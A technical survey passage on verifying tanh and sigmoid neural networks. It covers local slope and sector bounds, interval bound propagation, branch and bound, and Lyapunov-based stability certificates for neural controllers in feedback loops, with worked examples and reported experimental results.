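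Correct local slope bounds can greatly reduce a sensitivity bound. LipSDP gave a bound of 2 for f(u) = tanh(u + 5) + tanh(u − 5). If u lies between −1 and 1, the neurons' inputs lie in [4, 6] and [−6, −4], where the slope of tanh is at most 0.00134. The bound then falls to 0.0027. This is still about twice the true maximum slope of f, because only one neuron at a time can be at the steeper end of its interval.

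Xu and Sivaranjani prove that narrowing any neuron's slope bound never worsens the bound from such a semidefinite program. Hamelbeck and Schiffer use local slopes for recurrent tanh networks, starting from the fact that normalising the data keeps the network's inputs within known limits.

Known input ranges also tighten the constraints that link pairs of neurons. If two tanh neurons both have inputs in [3, 5], their outputs differ by at most 0.0099 times the difference between their inputs. If one has inputs in [3, 5] and the other in [−5, −3], their outputs differ by between 0.1999 and 0.332 times the difference between their inputs.

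### Interval bound propagation

A local bound can be false outside its interval, so the proof must first establish the interval.

The cheapest method is interval bound propagation. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, describe it with midpoints and radii. Suppose every output of one layer lies within a radius r of a midpoint m, where m and r are columns with one entry per neuron. The inputs to the next layer then have

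midpoint Wm + b and radius |W|r,

where |W| is the weight matrix with every entry replaced by its absolute value. Applying tanh to the two ends of each interval gives the output range, and the procedure repeats. It costs about as much as running the network twice. *Learning Quasi-LPV Models and Robust Control Invariant Sets with Reduced Conservativeness* (2025) notes that the endpoint rule is limited to monotonic activations, which is no obstacle for tanh and the sigmoid.

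For example, suppose u lies between −1 and 1. Two tanh neurons receive u + 4 and 2u and output y₁ and y₂, respectively, and a third tanh neuron receives 3y₁ − y₂ + 0.5.

| | Input range | Output range |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 3 to 5 | 0.9950 to 1.0000 |
| Neuron 2 | −2 to 2 | −0.9641 to 0.9641 |
| Neuron 3 | 2.521 to 4.464 | 0.9871 to 0.9998 |

The third neuron is therefore saturated for every allowed u. Its true input range is 2.536 to 4.449, so interval propagation loses little here.

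Interval propagation benefits from saturating activations in a way it doesn't from ReLU, because their outputs are bounded. Tanh outputs stay in [−1, 1], so the input to any neuron after the first layer differs from that neuron's bias by at most the sum of the absolute values of its weights. Even if u can be any real number, neuron 3 receives an input between −3.5 and 4.5, which gives it the sector [0.222, 1] instead of [0, 1]. For a sigmoid neuron, the input lies between the bias plus the sum of its negative weights and the bias plus the sum of its positive weights.

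This gain can be small in wide layers. For example, a neuron with 500 weights of size 0.1 and no bias has the range [−50, 50] and the lower slope 0.02. Sensitivity bounds may not improve, because the upper slope is still 1 on any range that contains zero. *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (2026) observes that local sensitivity bounds from bound propagation become uninformative when the set of inputs is large.

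### Why the ranges loosen with depth

Interval propagation treats the outputs of a layer as if they could vary independently. If two tanh neurons receive u and u + 0.1, with u between −1 and 1, their outputs lie in [−0.762, 0.762] and [−0.717, 0.801]. Subtracting the first interval from the second gives a range of −1.478 to 1.562. The true difference lies between 0.039 and 0.100, because both neurons depend on the same u.

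The error compounds from layer to layer. One example is a network of ten tanh layers, each with two neurons and no biases. Each layer applies tanh to the sum and the difference of the previous layer's two outputs, and the two network inputs lie between −0.001 and 0.001. Applying the weight matrix twice doubles a vector, so for small signals two layers double the range. Interval propagation computes half-widths with the −1 in the matrix replaced by 1, so its range quadruples instead. After ten layers the true outputs stay within about 0.032 of zero, but interval propagation gives a bound of 0.726.

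In *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023) measured this effect by tightness, which is the width of the smallest interval containing the true outputs divided by the width that interval propagation gives. For networks with random initial weights and no activation functions, they prove that the expected ratio falls like one over the square root of the layer width. With 500 neurons between two weight matrices, it is about 0.056, so the computed interval is about 18 times too wide. With four weight matrices and at least 500 neurons in each inner layer, their bound on the ratio is 0.056², or an interval more than 300 times too wide.

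The same trends were confirmed on ReLU networks. In a tanh network, the output ranges can still widen to the full [−1, 1] after a few layers, and they then add nothing to the global constraint 1 − y² ≥ 0.

Training affects how tight interval bounds are. Mao and colleagues trained the same image classifier in two ways, for pixel changes of up to 2/255. Training on worst-case examples, without interval bounds, gave a tightness of 0.001 and an accuracy of 81.2 percent. Training directly on the interval bounds gave a tightness of 0.803 and an accuracy of 63.0 percent. A designer can thus make a network easy to analyse, but its accuracy falls considerably.

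Xu and Sivaranjani compute better ranges by evaluating the network at the centre of the input set and bounding how far each neuron's input can move from its value there. This bound is the radius of the input set times a bound on the neuron's sensitivity to the network input. Each layer's ranges give local slopes, which tighten the sensitivity bounds for the next layer. In the ten-layer example, each weight matrix has norm √2, so the total sensitivity is at most 32. The square of allowed inputs fits in a circle of radius 0.00142, so the outputs stay within 0.046 of zero, close to the true limit of 0.032.

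In all these methods, a layer's range depends only on earlier layers. In a feedback loop, the output returns to the input, so the ranges have to be proved together with stability.

### A saturated neuron and the choice of centre

Even an accurate input range helps little if the sector is centred at the wrong point. For a tanh neuron with inputs between 3 and 5, the gain tanh(x)/x falls from 0.332 at x = 3 to 0.200 at x = 5, so the sector about the origin is [0.200, 0.332]. This is much narrower than [0, 1], yet it allows any output from 0.6 to 0.995 at x = 3 and from 1.0 to 1.66 at x = 5. The true output only rises from 0.9951 to 0.9999.

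(A program must round such numbers outward. With a lower slope of exactly 0.2, the sector would exclude the true output at x = 5, because 0.2 · 5 = 1 and tanh(5) is slightly less.)

The sector about the origin is loose because it bounds the ratio y/x, which changes with x even when y is almost constant. The line y = 0.25x satisfies the sector throughout the interval, and a neuron that followed this line would pass a quarter of every input disturbance to its output.

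A sector about a point on the flat part describes how the output changes from there. Yin and colleagues call this an offset local sector. With the centre (c, tanh(c)), the condition for x between l and h is

(y − tanh(c) − a(x − c))(b(x − c) − y + tanh(c)) ≥ 0.

With c = 4, the line from the centre to the curve at x = 3 has slope 0.0043 and the line to x = 5 has slope 0.0006. All other slopes from the centre lie between these two, because tanh flattens steadily for positive inputs, so the sector is about [0.0006, 0.0043]. Other centres give these results:

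| Centre | Sector on [3, 5], rounded | Widest range of outputs allowed at one input |
|---|---|---|
| x = 0 | [0.200, 0.332] | 0.659, at x = 5 |
| x = 3 | [0.0024, 0.0099] | 0.0149, at x = 5 |
| x = 4 | [0.0006, 0.0043] | 0.0037, at x = 3 and x = 5 |
| x = 5 | [0.0002, 0.0024] | 0.0045, at x = 3 |

For the same input range, moving the sector's centre from the origin to x = 4 narrows the widest gap by a factor of nearly 180. The output-range constraint has no centre and is nearly as tight here, allowing a width of 0.0049 at every input. The sector about x = 4 also shows that the output rises very little as the input increases.

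On [3, 5], the slope of tanh lies between about 0.0002 and 0.0099, compared with a global upper bound of 1. This local bound applies to any two points in the interval, so it needs no centre and is the natural choice for sensitivity analysis.

For a set of images around a given photograph, a sensible centre is the input that the neuron receives for the unchanged photograph. In a feedback loop, Yin and colleagues use the neuron's input at equilibrium. An offset sector has nonzero entries in the last row and column of its matrix, unless the proof measures all quantities from the centre. With k = tanh(c), twice the constraint has the matrix:

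| | x | y | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **x** | −2ab | a + b | 2abc − (a + b)k |
| **y** | a + b | −2 | 2k − (a + b)c |
| **1** | 2abc − (a + b)k | 2k − (a + b)c | −2abc² + 2(a + b)ck − 2k² |

If the interval crosses zero, its ends may no longer determine both the lower and upper slopes. For tanh with c = 1 on [−2, 2], the lines from the centre to the two ends have slopes of 0.575 and 0.202, but the line to x ≈ −0.46 has slope 0.816. The lower slope is still the smaller of the two end values, as in the formula that Yin and colleagues give for tanh. For the upper slope they use 1 and note that it can be tightened, and in this example 0.817 is enough.

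### Ranges that reach the steep part

All of these gains depend on the interval staying away from zero. If the upper end is 5, the largest slope depends on the lower end as follows:

| Lower end of the interval | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 or less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest slope of tanh | 0.0099 | 0.071 | 0.420 | 1 |

For tanh on [−1, 5], the slope bound is about [0.0002, 1], which is almost the global bound of [0, 1]. The sector about the origin is about [0.200, 1]. Together with the output range, this sector raises the smallest allowed output at x = 4 from 0 to 0.8, but the true output there is 0.9993.

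Ranges that contain zero weaken sensitivity bounds more than other bounds. If every neuron's range contains zero, LipSDP has the same limit as in the global case, the norm of the product of the weight matrices. Loose ranges can cause this even when the neurons are saturated, because interval propagation may extend a range across zero when the neuron's input never reaches it.

### Splitting the interval

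One remedy is to cut an interval into pieces, prove the property on each piece with its own local bounds, and combine the proofs. Consider again f(u) = tanh(u + 5) + tanh(u − 5), now for every real u. Each neuron's input can be zero, where its slope is 1, so the sensitivity bound without cutting is 2. If we cut at u = 0, then for u ≤ 0 the second neuron's input is at most −5, where its slope is below 0.0002. The first neuron's slope is at most 1, so the bound on this half is 1.0002. By symmetry, the same bound holds on the other half. Any change from a negative to a positive u can be split at zero, with the bound applied to each part, so 1.0002 is a bound for the whole line. This is very close to the true value.

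The single cut works so well because the two neurons are steep at different inputs. If several neurons are steep at the same input, cutting cannot bring the bound below the real sensitivity there.

Where to split a neuron's input range depends on the constraint. Zero is a natural choice for bounds built from tangents and chords, because the curvature of both sigmoid and tanh changes sign there. For slope bounds on a tanh neuron with input range [−1, 5], splitting at zero doesn't lower the maximum slope on either piece, since both still contain the steepest point. Splitting at 2 gives one piece, [2, 5], where the slope is at most 0.071.

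Computation grows quickly with the number of cuts. For the same two neurons, which receive u and u + 0.1 with u between −1 and 1, interval propagation bounds the difference of their outputs by 1.562 without cuts, 0.1994 with 20 equal pieces and 0.1099 with 200. The global link between the two neurons gives a bound of 0.1 without any cuts. For a network with ten inputs, cutting each into 20 pieces would give about 10¹³ boxes.

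Verifiers therefore usually split the input ranges of selected neurons instead, a procedure called branch and bound. They discard each piece where they prove the property and split the others again. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) describes the search tree as growing exponentially, and notes that verifiers tighten the bounds again after each split to limit that growth. Splitting ten neurons once each can produce 1,024 subproblems. At the 17.6 seconds that Khalife and colleagues needed to solve one semidefinite program with 384 tanh neurons, solving them one after another would take about five hours.

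In *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities*, Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024) avoid much of this computation by enclosing each neuron's curve between two straight lines instead of using quadratic constraints, and by processing many subproblems in parallel. For each possible input range, they compute in advance the cutting point that leaves the smallest area between the lines. This step took 49 seconds for a sigmoid network and 55 seconds for a tanh network.

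They tested it on image classifiers with pixel changes of up to 1/255 and a limit of 300 seconds per image. They had first removed images that were easy to verify and images for which an attack succeeded. Out of 100 remaining images per network, the method verified these numbers:

| Network | Without cutting | With cutting |
|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid, 4 layers of 100 neurons | 28 | 58 |
| Sigmoid, 4 layers of 500 neurons | 16 | 24 |
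| Tanh, 4 layers of 100 neurons | 25 | 49 |
| Tanh, 6 layers of 100 neurons | 6 | 10 |

Most of the gain came from a better choice of which neuron to cut. On the first network, cutting in the middle verified 34 images with an older selection rule and 57 with the new one. Optimising the cutting points added one more.

Cutting helped less when the initial ranges were poor. On a handwritten-digit network with nine layers of 100 sigmoid neurons, Shi and colleagues verified 62 of 100 images both with and without cutting, though attacks had ruled out only eight. They attribute this to initial bounds that were too loose on the remaining images, possibly because the network had not been trained for robustness.

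## Local bounds inside feedback loops

Interval bound propagation starts from a known set of inputs, but when a network controls a machine, its inputs are the machine's states, which depend on the network's earlier outputs. A local bound on a neuron is then valid only if the state stays in some range, and proving that it stays there requires the local bound. To avoid this circularity, one can argue by induction over time, assuming that the current state is in a set and using the bounds valid on that set to prove that the next state is in it too.

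### One neuron in a loop

Take the loop

x⁺ = 1.2x − 0.7·tanh(x),

where x is both the state and the neuron's input. Without the neuron, the state would grow by 20 percent per step. The neuron pushes back, but never by more than 0.7.

The global sector [0, 1] can't prove that the loop x⁺ = 1.2x − 0.7 tanh(x) is stable, because the sector contains the line y = 0, for which x⁺ = 1.2x and the state grows. If tanh(x) is replaced by a line y = dx, the state shrinks only if 1.2 − 0.7d is below 1, so d must exceed 2/7. The gain tanh(x)/x stays above 2/7 while |x| is below about 3.49.

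For |x| ≤ 3.3 the gain is at least 0.302, so the local sector [0.3, 1] holds there. The S-procedure then gives the identity

(0.99x)² − (1.2x − 0.7y)² = 1.98(y − 0.3x)(x − y) + 1.49(y − 0.3x)².

The first term on the right is non-negative by the local sector and the second is a square, so |x⁺| ≤ 0.99|x|. The next state is therefore also between −3.3 and 3.3, so the local sector holds again and the same argument applies at every later step. The state shrinks by at least 1 percent at each step, so it converges to zero.

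The same proof works for any interval [−r, r] with r below 3.49. No proof could go further, because at x ≈ ±3.49 the neuron's effect exactly cancels the growth and the state stays where it is, while beyond that the state grows. Starting from 3, the state is about 0.83 after ten steps and 0.001 after twenty. Starting from 4, it is about 6.6 after ten steps and 22.7 after twenty. The local sector thus certifies the exact region of attraction, the set of starting states from which the loop returns to its equilibrium.

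### A second state

With one state, moving closer to zero and staying in the interval are the same thing. This is no longer true with two. Add a state z that feeds into x and halves at every step:

x⁺ = 1.2x − 0.7·tanh(x) + z, z⁺ = z/2.

If the loop starts at x = 3 and z = 1, the neuron's input is inside [−3.3, 3.3], so the sector [0.3, 1] holds at this point. But the next x is about 3.90, which is outside the interval, and x then grows without limit.

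The proof needs a set that the state cannot leave. The usual choice is an ellipse on which a quadratic function of the state, called a Lyapunov function, decreases at every step. One candidate is V = x² + cz². If |x| ≤ r, then x⁺ = fx + z with f between 0.5 and 1.2 − 0.7·tanh(r)/r. V decreases for all these f if c is larger than 4/(3(1 − f²)) for the largest f. Inside the ellipse V ≤ r², |x| is at most r, so the sector is valid and V decreases. The state therefore never leaves the ellipse.

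| Assumed limit r on the neuron's input | Lower slope of the sector | Largest z in the ellipse | Area of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.762 | 0.65 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 0.482 | 0.88 | 5.5 |
| 2.7 | 0.367 | 0.78 | 6.6 |
| 3.3 | 0.302 | 0.43 | 4.5 |

Increasing r leaves more room for the ellipse but loosens the sector, which forces the ellipse to be thin. The ellipse's area is largest near r = 2.7. The ellipses also miss many starting states from which the loop converges, such as x = 0 and z = 2. A tilted ellipse could cover more of these states.

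### The theorem of Yin, Seiler and Arcak

Yin and colleagues proved the general version of this argument. Their plant is linear, s⁺ = As + Bu, and its state s can have any dimension. A network with any number of layers computes the control u from s. They assume an equilibrium s*, at which neuron i has input xᵢ* and output yᵢ*.

The first step is to assume that the input of each first-layer neuron stays within δᵢ of its equilibrium value xᵢ*. Interval bound propagation then gives ranges for all later layers, and each neuron gets a local sector [aᵢ, bᵢ] centred at its equilibrium point (xᵢ*, yᵢ*). The next step is to solve a semidefinite program for a positive definite matrix P and multipliers λᵢ ≥ 0 that meet two conditions.

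The decrease condition uses V(s) = (s − s*)ᵀP(s − s*). Writing Δ for a deviation from equilibrium, it requires

V(s⁺) − V(s) + Σ λᵢ(Δyᵢ − aᵢΔxᵢ)(bᵢΔxᵢ − Δyᵢ) < 0

for all deviations Δs and Δy that are not both zero. Each Δxᵢ is a linear function of Δs and Δy, so this is a single matrix inequality. While the sectors hold, the sum is non-negative and V must decrease.

The containment condition keeps the ellipsoid V ≤ 1 inside the assumed range. Let Wᵢ be the row of weights of first-layer neuron i. The largest |WᵢΔs| on the ellipsoid is the square root of WᵢP⁻¹Wᵢᵀ, so the condition is WᵢP⁻¹Wᵢᵀ ≤ δᵢ². This is equivalent to requiring that the matrix with block rows

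(δᵢ², Wᵢ) and (Wᵢᵀ, P)

be positive semidefinite, which is linear in P. Later layers need no such condition, because their ranges follow from the first layer's.

If the state is in the ellipsoid, the containment condition ensures that the sector bounds hold. The decrease condition then makes V smaller, so the next state is also in the ellipsoid. By induction, the state stays there and converges to s*. In the example with x and z, W is (1, 0) and P has 1/r² and c/r² on its diagonal, so WP⁻¹Wᵀ equals r² and the containment condition holds with equality.

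The sectors have to be centred at the equilibrium s*. V(s⁺) and V(s) are both zero there, so the sector terms must be zero as well. For a tanh neuron with xᵢ* = 1 and a sector about the origin, y(x − y) is about 0.18 at s*, so the decrease condition fails.

Both conditions are linear in P and the multipliers only when the ranges δᵢ are fixed. Yin and colleagues point out the same trade-off as in the table above. They suggest using one δ for all first-layer neurons, trying a grid of values, and keeping the value that gives the largest ellipsoid.

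### A pendulum and a car

Yin and colleagues tested the method on an inverted pendulum with a mass of 0.15 kg and a length of 0.5 m. The controller has two layers of 32 tanh neurons and no biases, and was trained with reinforcement learning to keep the pendulum upright with a torque of at most 0.7 Nm. The global sector cannot prove stability because it includes the case where every tanh is replaced by zero, which would produce no torque and let the pendulum fall.

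The pendulum is not linear, because gravity acts through sin θ, where θ is the angle from upright. Yin and colleagues write sin θ as θ minus a remainder, which lies in the sector [0, 0.087] for angles up to 0.73 radians (about 42 degrees). They treat the torque limit as another function with a local sector. For the first-layer neurons, they assume inputs within ±0.1, where tanh is almost a straight line and has the sector [0.996, 1].

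The semidefinite program found an ellipse of starting angles and speeds inside these ranges, which confirms both assumptions. The local bounds help here because they exclude low gains near the equilibrium. The flat parts of tanh play no role in the first layer.

In the second test, a car travelling at 28 m/s has to follow a lane. Its four states are the distance to the lane edge, the heading error and their rates of change. The network again has two layers of 32 tanh neurons, and the steering angle is limited to 30 degrees. Yin and colleagues also added an uncertain disturbance to the steering, which can be the output of any stable linear system with gain up to 0.1, and required the proof to cover all such systems.

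One study compared local sectors alone with local sectors plus constraints that link each neuron's values at consecutive time steps. The added constraints are a simple case of the Zames–Falb multipliers. They can't exclude straight lines, but the local sectors already exclude the lines with low gain.

| | Local sectors only | With links between time steps |
|---|---|---|
| Trace of P at δ = 0.6 (smaller is better) | 4.4 | 2.9 |
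| Determinant of P⁻¹ at δ = 0.6 | 320,000 | 1,100,000 |
| Largest δ with a proof | 0.67 | 1.4 |
| Lower slope of tanh at that δ | 0.873 | 0.632 |

The ellipsoid's volume is proportional to the square root of the determinant, though Yin and colleagues describe it as proportional to the determinant itself. The links therefore enlarge the certified region's volume by a factor of about 1.9, not 3.4. They also add one state per neuron to the analysis, or 64 for this network, which makes P much larger.

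### Integral action and the global sector

La Bella and colleagues put the tanh neurons in the plant model instead of the controller. They train a recurrent network on data from a process and then design a linear feedback law for it. Their global condition requires stability at both gain 0 and gain 1, with a single quadratic function that decreases in both cases.

A very common controller component rules this out. An integrator is a controller state that adds up the tracking error,

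(new total) = (old total) + (target − measured output),

and engineers use it to remove steady errors. In the loop that La Bella and colleagues study, every state of the plant model is the output of a tanh neuron. At gain 0 the plant's output is therefore always zero, and with a target of zero the integrator's total never changes. A total that never decays is not stable, whatever feedback gains the designer picks.

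### The condition for saturating actuators

Engineers had already met this problem with actuators such as valves and motors, which respond linearly up to a limit and then stop. The standard model is the hard saturation sat(x), which equals x between −1 and 1 and stays at ±1 outside. Let s be the state of the loop and h a fixed vector. Then

(x − sat(x))·(sat(x) + h·s) ≥ 0 whenever |h·s| ≤ 1.

The first factor is zero if |x| ≤ 1. If x > 1, the first factor is positive and the second is 1 + h·s, which is at least 0. If x < −1, the first factor is negative and the second is at most 0. The product is therefore never negative. La Bella and colleagues credit this condition to Gomes da Silva and Tarbouriech (2005).

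With h = 0, the condition is the global sector bound. Other choices of h exclude low gains, but only in a limited region. For the loop x⁺ = 1.2x − 0.7·sat(x), take h·s = −x/r, which is allowed for |x| ≤ r. The condition then puts the output between x/r and x, so each step multiplies the size of the state by at most 1.2 − 0.7/r. This factor is below 1 for r < 3.5, which again gives the exact region of attraction. With several states, h can point in any direction, and solving one semidefinite program gives both h and the ellipsoid.

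The condition is false for tanh. If x is positive and h·s = −1, the second factor becomes tanh(x) − 1, which is negative. La Bella and colleagues therefore write

tanh(x) = sat(x) − ψ(x)

and bound the remainder ψ separately. The ratio ψ(x)/x rises until x = 1, where it is 1 − tanh(1), and falls afterwards. The remainder thus lies in the sector [0, 0.2384], with the upper number rounded up slightly in a strict proof. For softsign the upper slope is 0.5, and they use 0.52. The program now has two multipliers per neuron, one for the saturation and one for the remainder.

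The sector for ψ is loose far from the origin, where the true remainder tends to zero. In the loop x⁺ = 1.2x − 0.7·tanh(x), it adds 0.7·0.2384 to the worst-case growth factor, so the method certifies convergence only for |x| < 1.9, although the loop converges for |x| < 3.49. For some loops, the method certifies no region at all. The loop x⁺ = 1.2x − 0.25·tanh(x) converges from every |x| below about 0.888, but the constraints allow a growth factor of 0.95 + 0.25·0.2384, or about 1.01, even for tiny states.

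### A sector on an adjustable interval

The other method that La Bella and colleagues propose applies a local sector to tanh directly and lets its interval vary. They introduce a number k > 0 for each neuron and require y ≥ k(x − y) for positive x, with the signs reversed for negative x. This means that y/x is at least k/(k + 1):

| k | Lower slope | Valid for inputs within |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.286 | ±3.49 |
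| 0.5 | 0.333 | ±2.98 |
| 1 | 0.5 | ±1.91 |
| 2 | 0.667 | ±1.28 |

A containment condition like that of Yin and colleagues keeps the ellipsoid inside the interval where the local sector bound holds. For x⁺ = 1.2x − 0.7·tanh(x), the state shrinks whenever k = tanh(x)/x is above 2/7, which is true for 0 < |x| < 3.49 (approximately). The method can certify every smaller interval around the origin, so it recovers the whole region of attraction.

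La Bella and colleagues prove that a suitable k exists exactly when the loop is stable with every neuron at gain 1, which is how the loop behaves very close to the origin, where tanh(x) is almost x. The integrator then doesn't prevent a stability proof. For the loop with 0.25·tanh(x), any k above 4 gives a proof.

The problem is non-convex because k multiplies another unknown. The method is to solve a semidefinite program at the smallest workable k, raise k in small steps, solve again at each step, and keep the largest ellipsoid.

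### The pH experiment

La Bella and colleagues tested both methods on a standard simulated chemical neutralisation process. The control input is the flow rate of an alkaline liquid, between 14.35 and 16.35 mL/s, and the output is the pH. They collected 30,000 samples, one every 25 seconds, and used 70 percent for training and the rest for validation. The model was an echo state network, a recurrent network in which training adjusts only the output weights. With three tanh states it reached a fit of 73 percent, where 100 percent is an exact match.

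They then designed a controller with an integrator for this model. The design had to limit the effect of disturbances as well as certify stability.

| | Global sector | Saturation plus remainder | Adjustable interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result with 3 states | no solution | solution, larger region | solution, smaller region |
| Larger networks | – | numerical problems above 3 states | solution at every size tested, up to 50 states |

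The saturation method gave the larger region here, unlike in the one-neuron loop. This is probably because it can limit the state in any direction, while the adjustable interval only limits each neuron's own input. La Bella and colleagues also raised k by the same amount for all neurons, which restricts the search further. With both methods, a stricter limit on the effect of disturbances shrank the certified region.

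The controllers also steered the simulated process to a pH of 7. The certificates apply to the echo state network and don't bound the difference between that network and the process.

### Changing the setpoint

The theorems of La Bella and colleagues apply to an equilibrium at the origin. A new setpoint moves the equilibrium, and the sectors must move with it. Ravasio, La Bella and colleagues (2025), in *Recurrent neural network-based robust control systems with regional properties*, avoid fixing a centre by using a local slope bound. With q = x − tanh(x) and k ≥ 1, they require

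Δq(Δx − kΔq) ≥ 0

for any two inputs in an interval that depends on k. This is equivalent to a slope of at least 1 − 1/k for tanh, which holds for |x| up to artanh(1/√k). With k = 1 the condition is the global slope bound.

This supports a stronger conclusion, that any two trajectories approach each other, but on a smaller region. In the loop x⁺ = 1.2x − 0.7·tanh(x), it requires k > 1.4 and therefore |x| below about 1.23. Further out, trajectories can separate at first. For example, the states 3 and 2.9 move to about 2.90 and 2.78, so the gap grows from 0.10 to 0.12, even though both trajectories converge to zero.

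Ravasio and colleagues use the bound to design a linear feedback law and an observer that estimates the hidden states of a recurrent network model from noisy measurements. They prove that the state reaches a neighbourhood of the setpoint whose size depends only on the disturbances, if the initial state estimate and its error lie in given ellipsoids. The design may have no solution if the disturbances are large or the setpoint is outside the interval. Because the ellipsoids may be small, Ravasio and colleagues add a controller that plans several steps ahead and steers the state into them from further away.

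### Local sectors in recent controllers

Some recent work returns to the setting of Yin and colleagues, where the network is the controller. *Local Stability and Region of Attraction Analysis for Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2025) considers loops whose states never become negative, such as chemical concentrations, and whose nonlinear part lies between two linear maps. If the system matrix has no negative off-diagonal entries with the lower map, and the system is stable with the upper map, then a quadratic Lyapunov function exists, and its level sets give estimates of the region of attraction. Checking only linear maps is not enough for loops in general, because Aizerman's conjecture is false.

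In *Imitation Learning with Safety and L^2 Stability Certificates for Boundary Control*, Biazetto, Fiacchini and colleagues (2025) control a system described by a reaction–diffusion equation, which models a substance that spreads along a rod and multiplies. The controller acts at one end of the rod. The state is the substance's concentration along the whole rod, which they split into infinitely many wave-like modes. In their example, the first two modes grow without control and all others decay.

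They trained a network with two layers of 10 tanh neurons to imitate a slower optimising controller, using only the first two modes as input. The network took about 0.011 milliseconds per decision, compared with 11 milliseconds for the original controller. They derived local sectors from assumed limits of 2 and 40 on the two modes, and trained the network to favour a large certified ellipse. All their conditions held when they required fast decay. When they required almost no decay, the ellipse grew but the check on the neglected modes failed. After they included a third mode, the check succeeded with a large region.

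For that check, Biazetto and colleagues sum the squared coefficients with which the control enters the neglected modes, and treat the result as finite. But the sum is infinite, because the squared coefficient of mode n in their equation is 2(n − ½)²π², which grows with n. One condition of their theorem, as printed, also requires a positive semidefinite matrix to be negative, which is impossible.

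The conclusion can be proved without the check, because the retained modes do not depend on the neglected ones. From any starting point inside the ellipse, the local sectors imply that the retained modes decay, and the control decays with them. Each neglected mode is stable by itself, and its response to the control shrinks like 1/n, so the squares of these responses have a finite sum.

*Stability-Constrained Imitation Learning for Performance-Guaranteed Neural Feedback Frequency Control in Microgrids* assumes a local sector for each neuron and imposes the decrease condition, but it gives no range for the neurons' inputs and no condition that keeps the state inside one. If the sector slopes are the global ones, 0 and 1, the proof holds for every state. With any tighter sector, it holds only as long as the inputs stay in the range where that sector is valid.

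The proof covers a linear model of the grid without load changes. The full model, with two diesel generators and three wind turbines, was tested only in simulation. After a sudden load increase of 0.75 MW, the frequency fell to about 59.35 Hz without the neural network and to about 59.5 Hz, the safety limit, with it.

The simulated controller also differs from the certified one. The certified network has no biases, so with tanh neurons its output at equilibrium is exactly zero. The trained network gave small nonzero outputs there, so the simulated controller has an added rule that sets small commands to zero. The stability conditions do not include that rule.

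## Several quadratic constraints per neuron

A local sector loosens as its input range widens, which limited the certified regions in feedback loops. One way to address this is to impose several quadratic constraints on the same neuron. Each constraint follows tanh closely on a different part of the curve, and the neuron's input and output must satisfy all of them.

### Why one sector is too loose

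Tanh is convex for negative inputs and concave for positive ones, so the two straight lines that bound a sector can't fit it closely over a wide range. For inputs between −3 and 3, the tightest sector about the origin is about [0.332, 1]. At x = 1 this sector allows outputs from 0.33 to 1, while tanh(1) is about 0.76.

Fazlyab and colleagues point out that activations other than the ReLU do not lie on the boundary of any sector, and suggest bounding them with sectors centred at several points. They illustrate this with three sectors whose intersection contains the tanh curve.

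### Two sectors around the bend

Newton and Papachristodoulou use two sectors, one on each side of x = 0, where the curve changes from bending upwards to bending downwards. They credit the construction to their 2021 conference paper on verification by polynomial optimisation. For an activation φ that is tanh or the sigmoid, it has four steps:

1. Choose a point xₘ > 0. The centre of the right sector is (xₘ, φ(xₘ)).
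2. Find the line through this centre that touches the curve at a point a₁ further left. This means solving φ′(a₁) = (φ(xₘ) − φ(a₁))/(xₘ − a₁) numerically. The slope of the line is the sector's upper slope.
3. Draw the line from the centre to the point of the curve at the end of the input range. Its slope is the lower slope.
4. Repeat the steps on the other side, with −xₘ, to get the left sector.

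The right sector is valid because the line from its centre to any other point of the curve has a slope between the sector's two bounds. That slope is largest where the line is tangent to the curve and smallest at one end of the range. A program should compare both ends and take the smaller slope. On a range symmetric about zero, the upper end gives the smaller slope for the right sector.

For tanh on [−3, 3] with xₘ = 1, the upper line touches the curve at a₁ ≈ −0.458 and has slope 0.816. The lower line has slope 0.117. The table compares the outputs allowed by one sector about the origin with those allowed by the two new sectors. Both rows also include the bound |y| ≤ tanh(3), which is the output range on this interval.

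| Input x | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tanh(x) | 0 | 0.462 | 0.762 | 0.964 | 0.995 |
| One sector | 0 | 0.166 to 0.5 | 0.332 to 0.995 | 0.663 to 0.995 | 0.995 |
| Two sectors | −0.055 to 0.055 | 0.353 to 0.463 | 0.762 | 0.878 to 0.995 | 0.995 |

The two sectors are much tighter except near x = 0, where they leave a small gap. Adding the sector about the origin as a third constraint closes this gap.

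The construction also works without a known input range. The lower slopes then become 0, and the sector [0, 0.817] about (1, tanh(1)) holds for every real x. At x = 10, this sector and the output range together restrict the output to between 0.76 and 1, while the generic constraints allow any value from 0 to 1.

The extra sector helps little when the input range is narrow. For inputs between −0.5 and 0.5, the single sector [0.924, 1] leaves a gap of at most 0.038. *Stability of Non-linear Neural Feedback Loops using Sum of Squares* (Newton and Papachristodoulou, 2022) therefore suggests using two sectors for neurons whose computed ranges are large.

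### What a proof can use of an intersection

The table overstates the gain, because the S-procedure doesn't work with the intersection directly. It adds the constraints up with fixed multipliers, so a proof uses only one weighted sum per neuron. Write m for tanh(1), a for the lower slope 0.117 and b for the upper slope 0.816. Adding the right and left sectors with equal weights and dividing by 2 gives

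(y − ax)(bx − y) + (m − a)(b − m) ≥ 0.

The constant (m − a)(b − m) is about 0.035. At x = 0, this sum allows outputs up to 0.19 in absolute value, while the two sectors imposed separately allow outputs only up to 0.055. The solver picks the weights that help most with the property in question, but it must use the same weights for every input.

Newton and Papachristodoulou reduce this loss by letting the multipliers vary. Each multiplier can be any polynomial in the network's variables that is a sum of squares, so it is never negative. A multiplier such as (1 + x)² puts more weight on a constraint for large positive x than for x near −1. If all multipliers are constants, the method reduces to the S-procedure.

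The tests used networks with random weights. The main comparison was with α,β-CROWN, which encloses each activation between straight lines and splits input ranges when that fails, and DeepPoly, which makes a single pass with straight-line bounds.

| Network | Constant multipliers | Quadratic multipliers | α,β-CROWN | DeepPoly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid, 5 layers of 25 neurons | 71.0 s | too expensive | 38.9 s | 0.05 s |
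| Tanh, 12 layers of 5 neurons | 2.0 s | 462 s | 208 s | 0.2 s |

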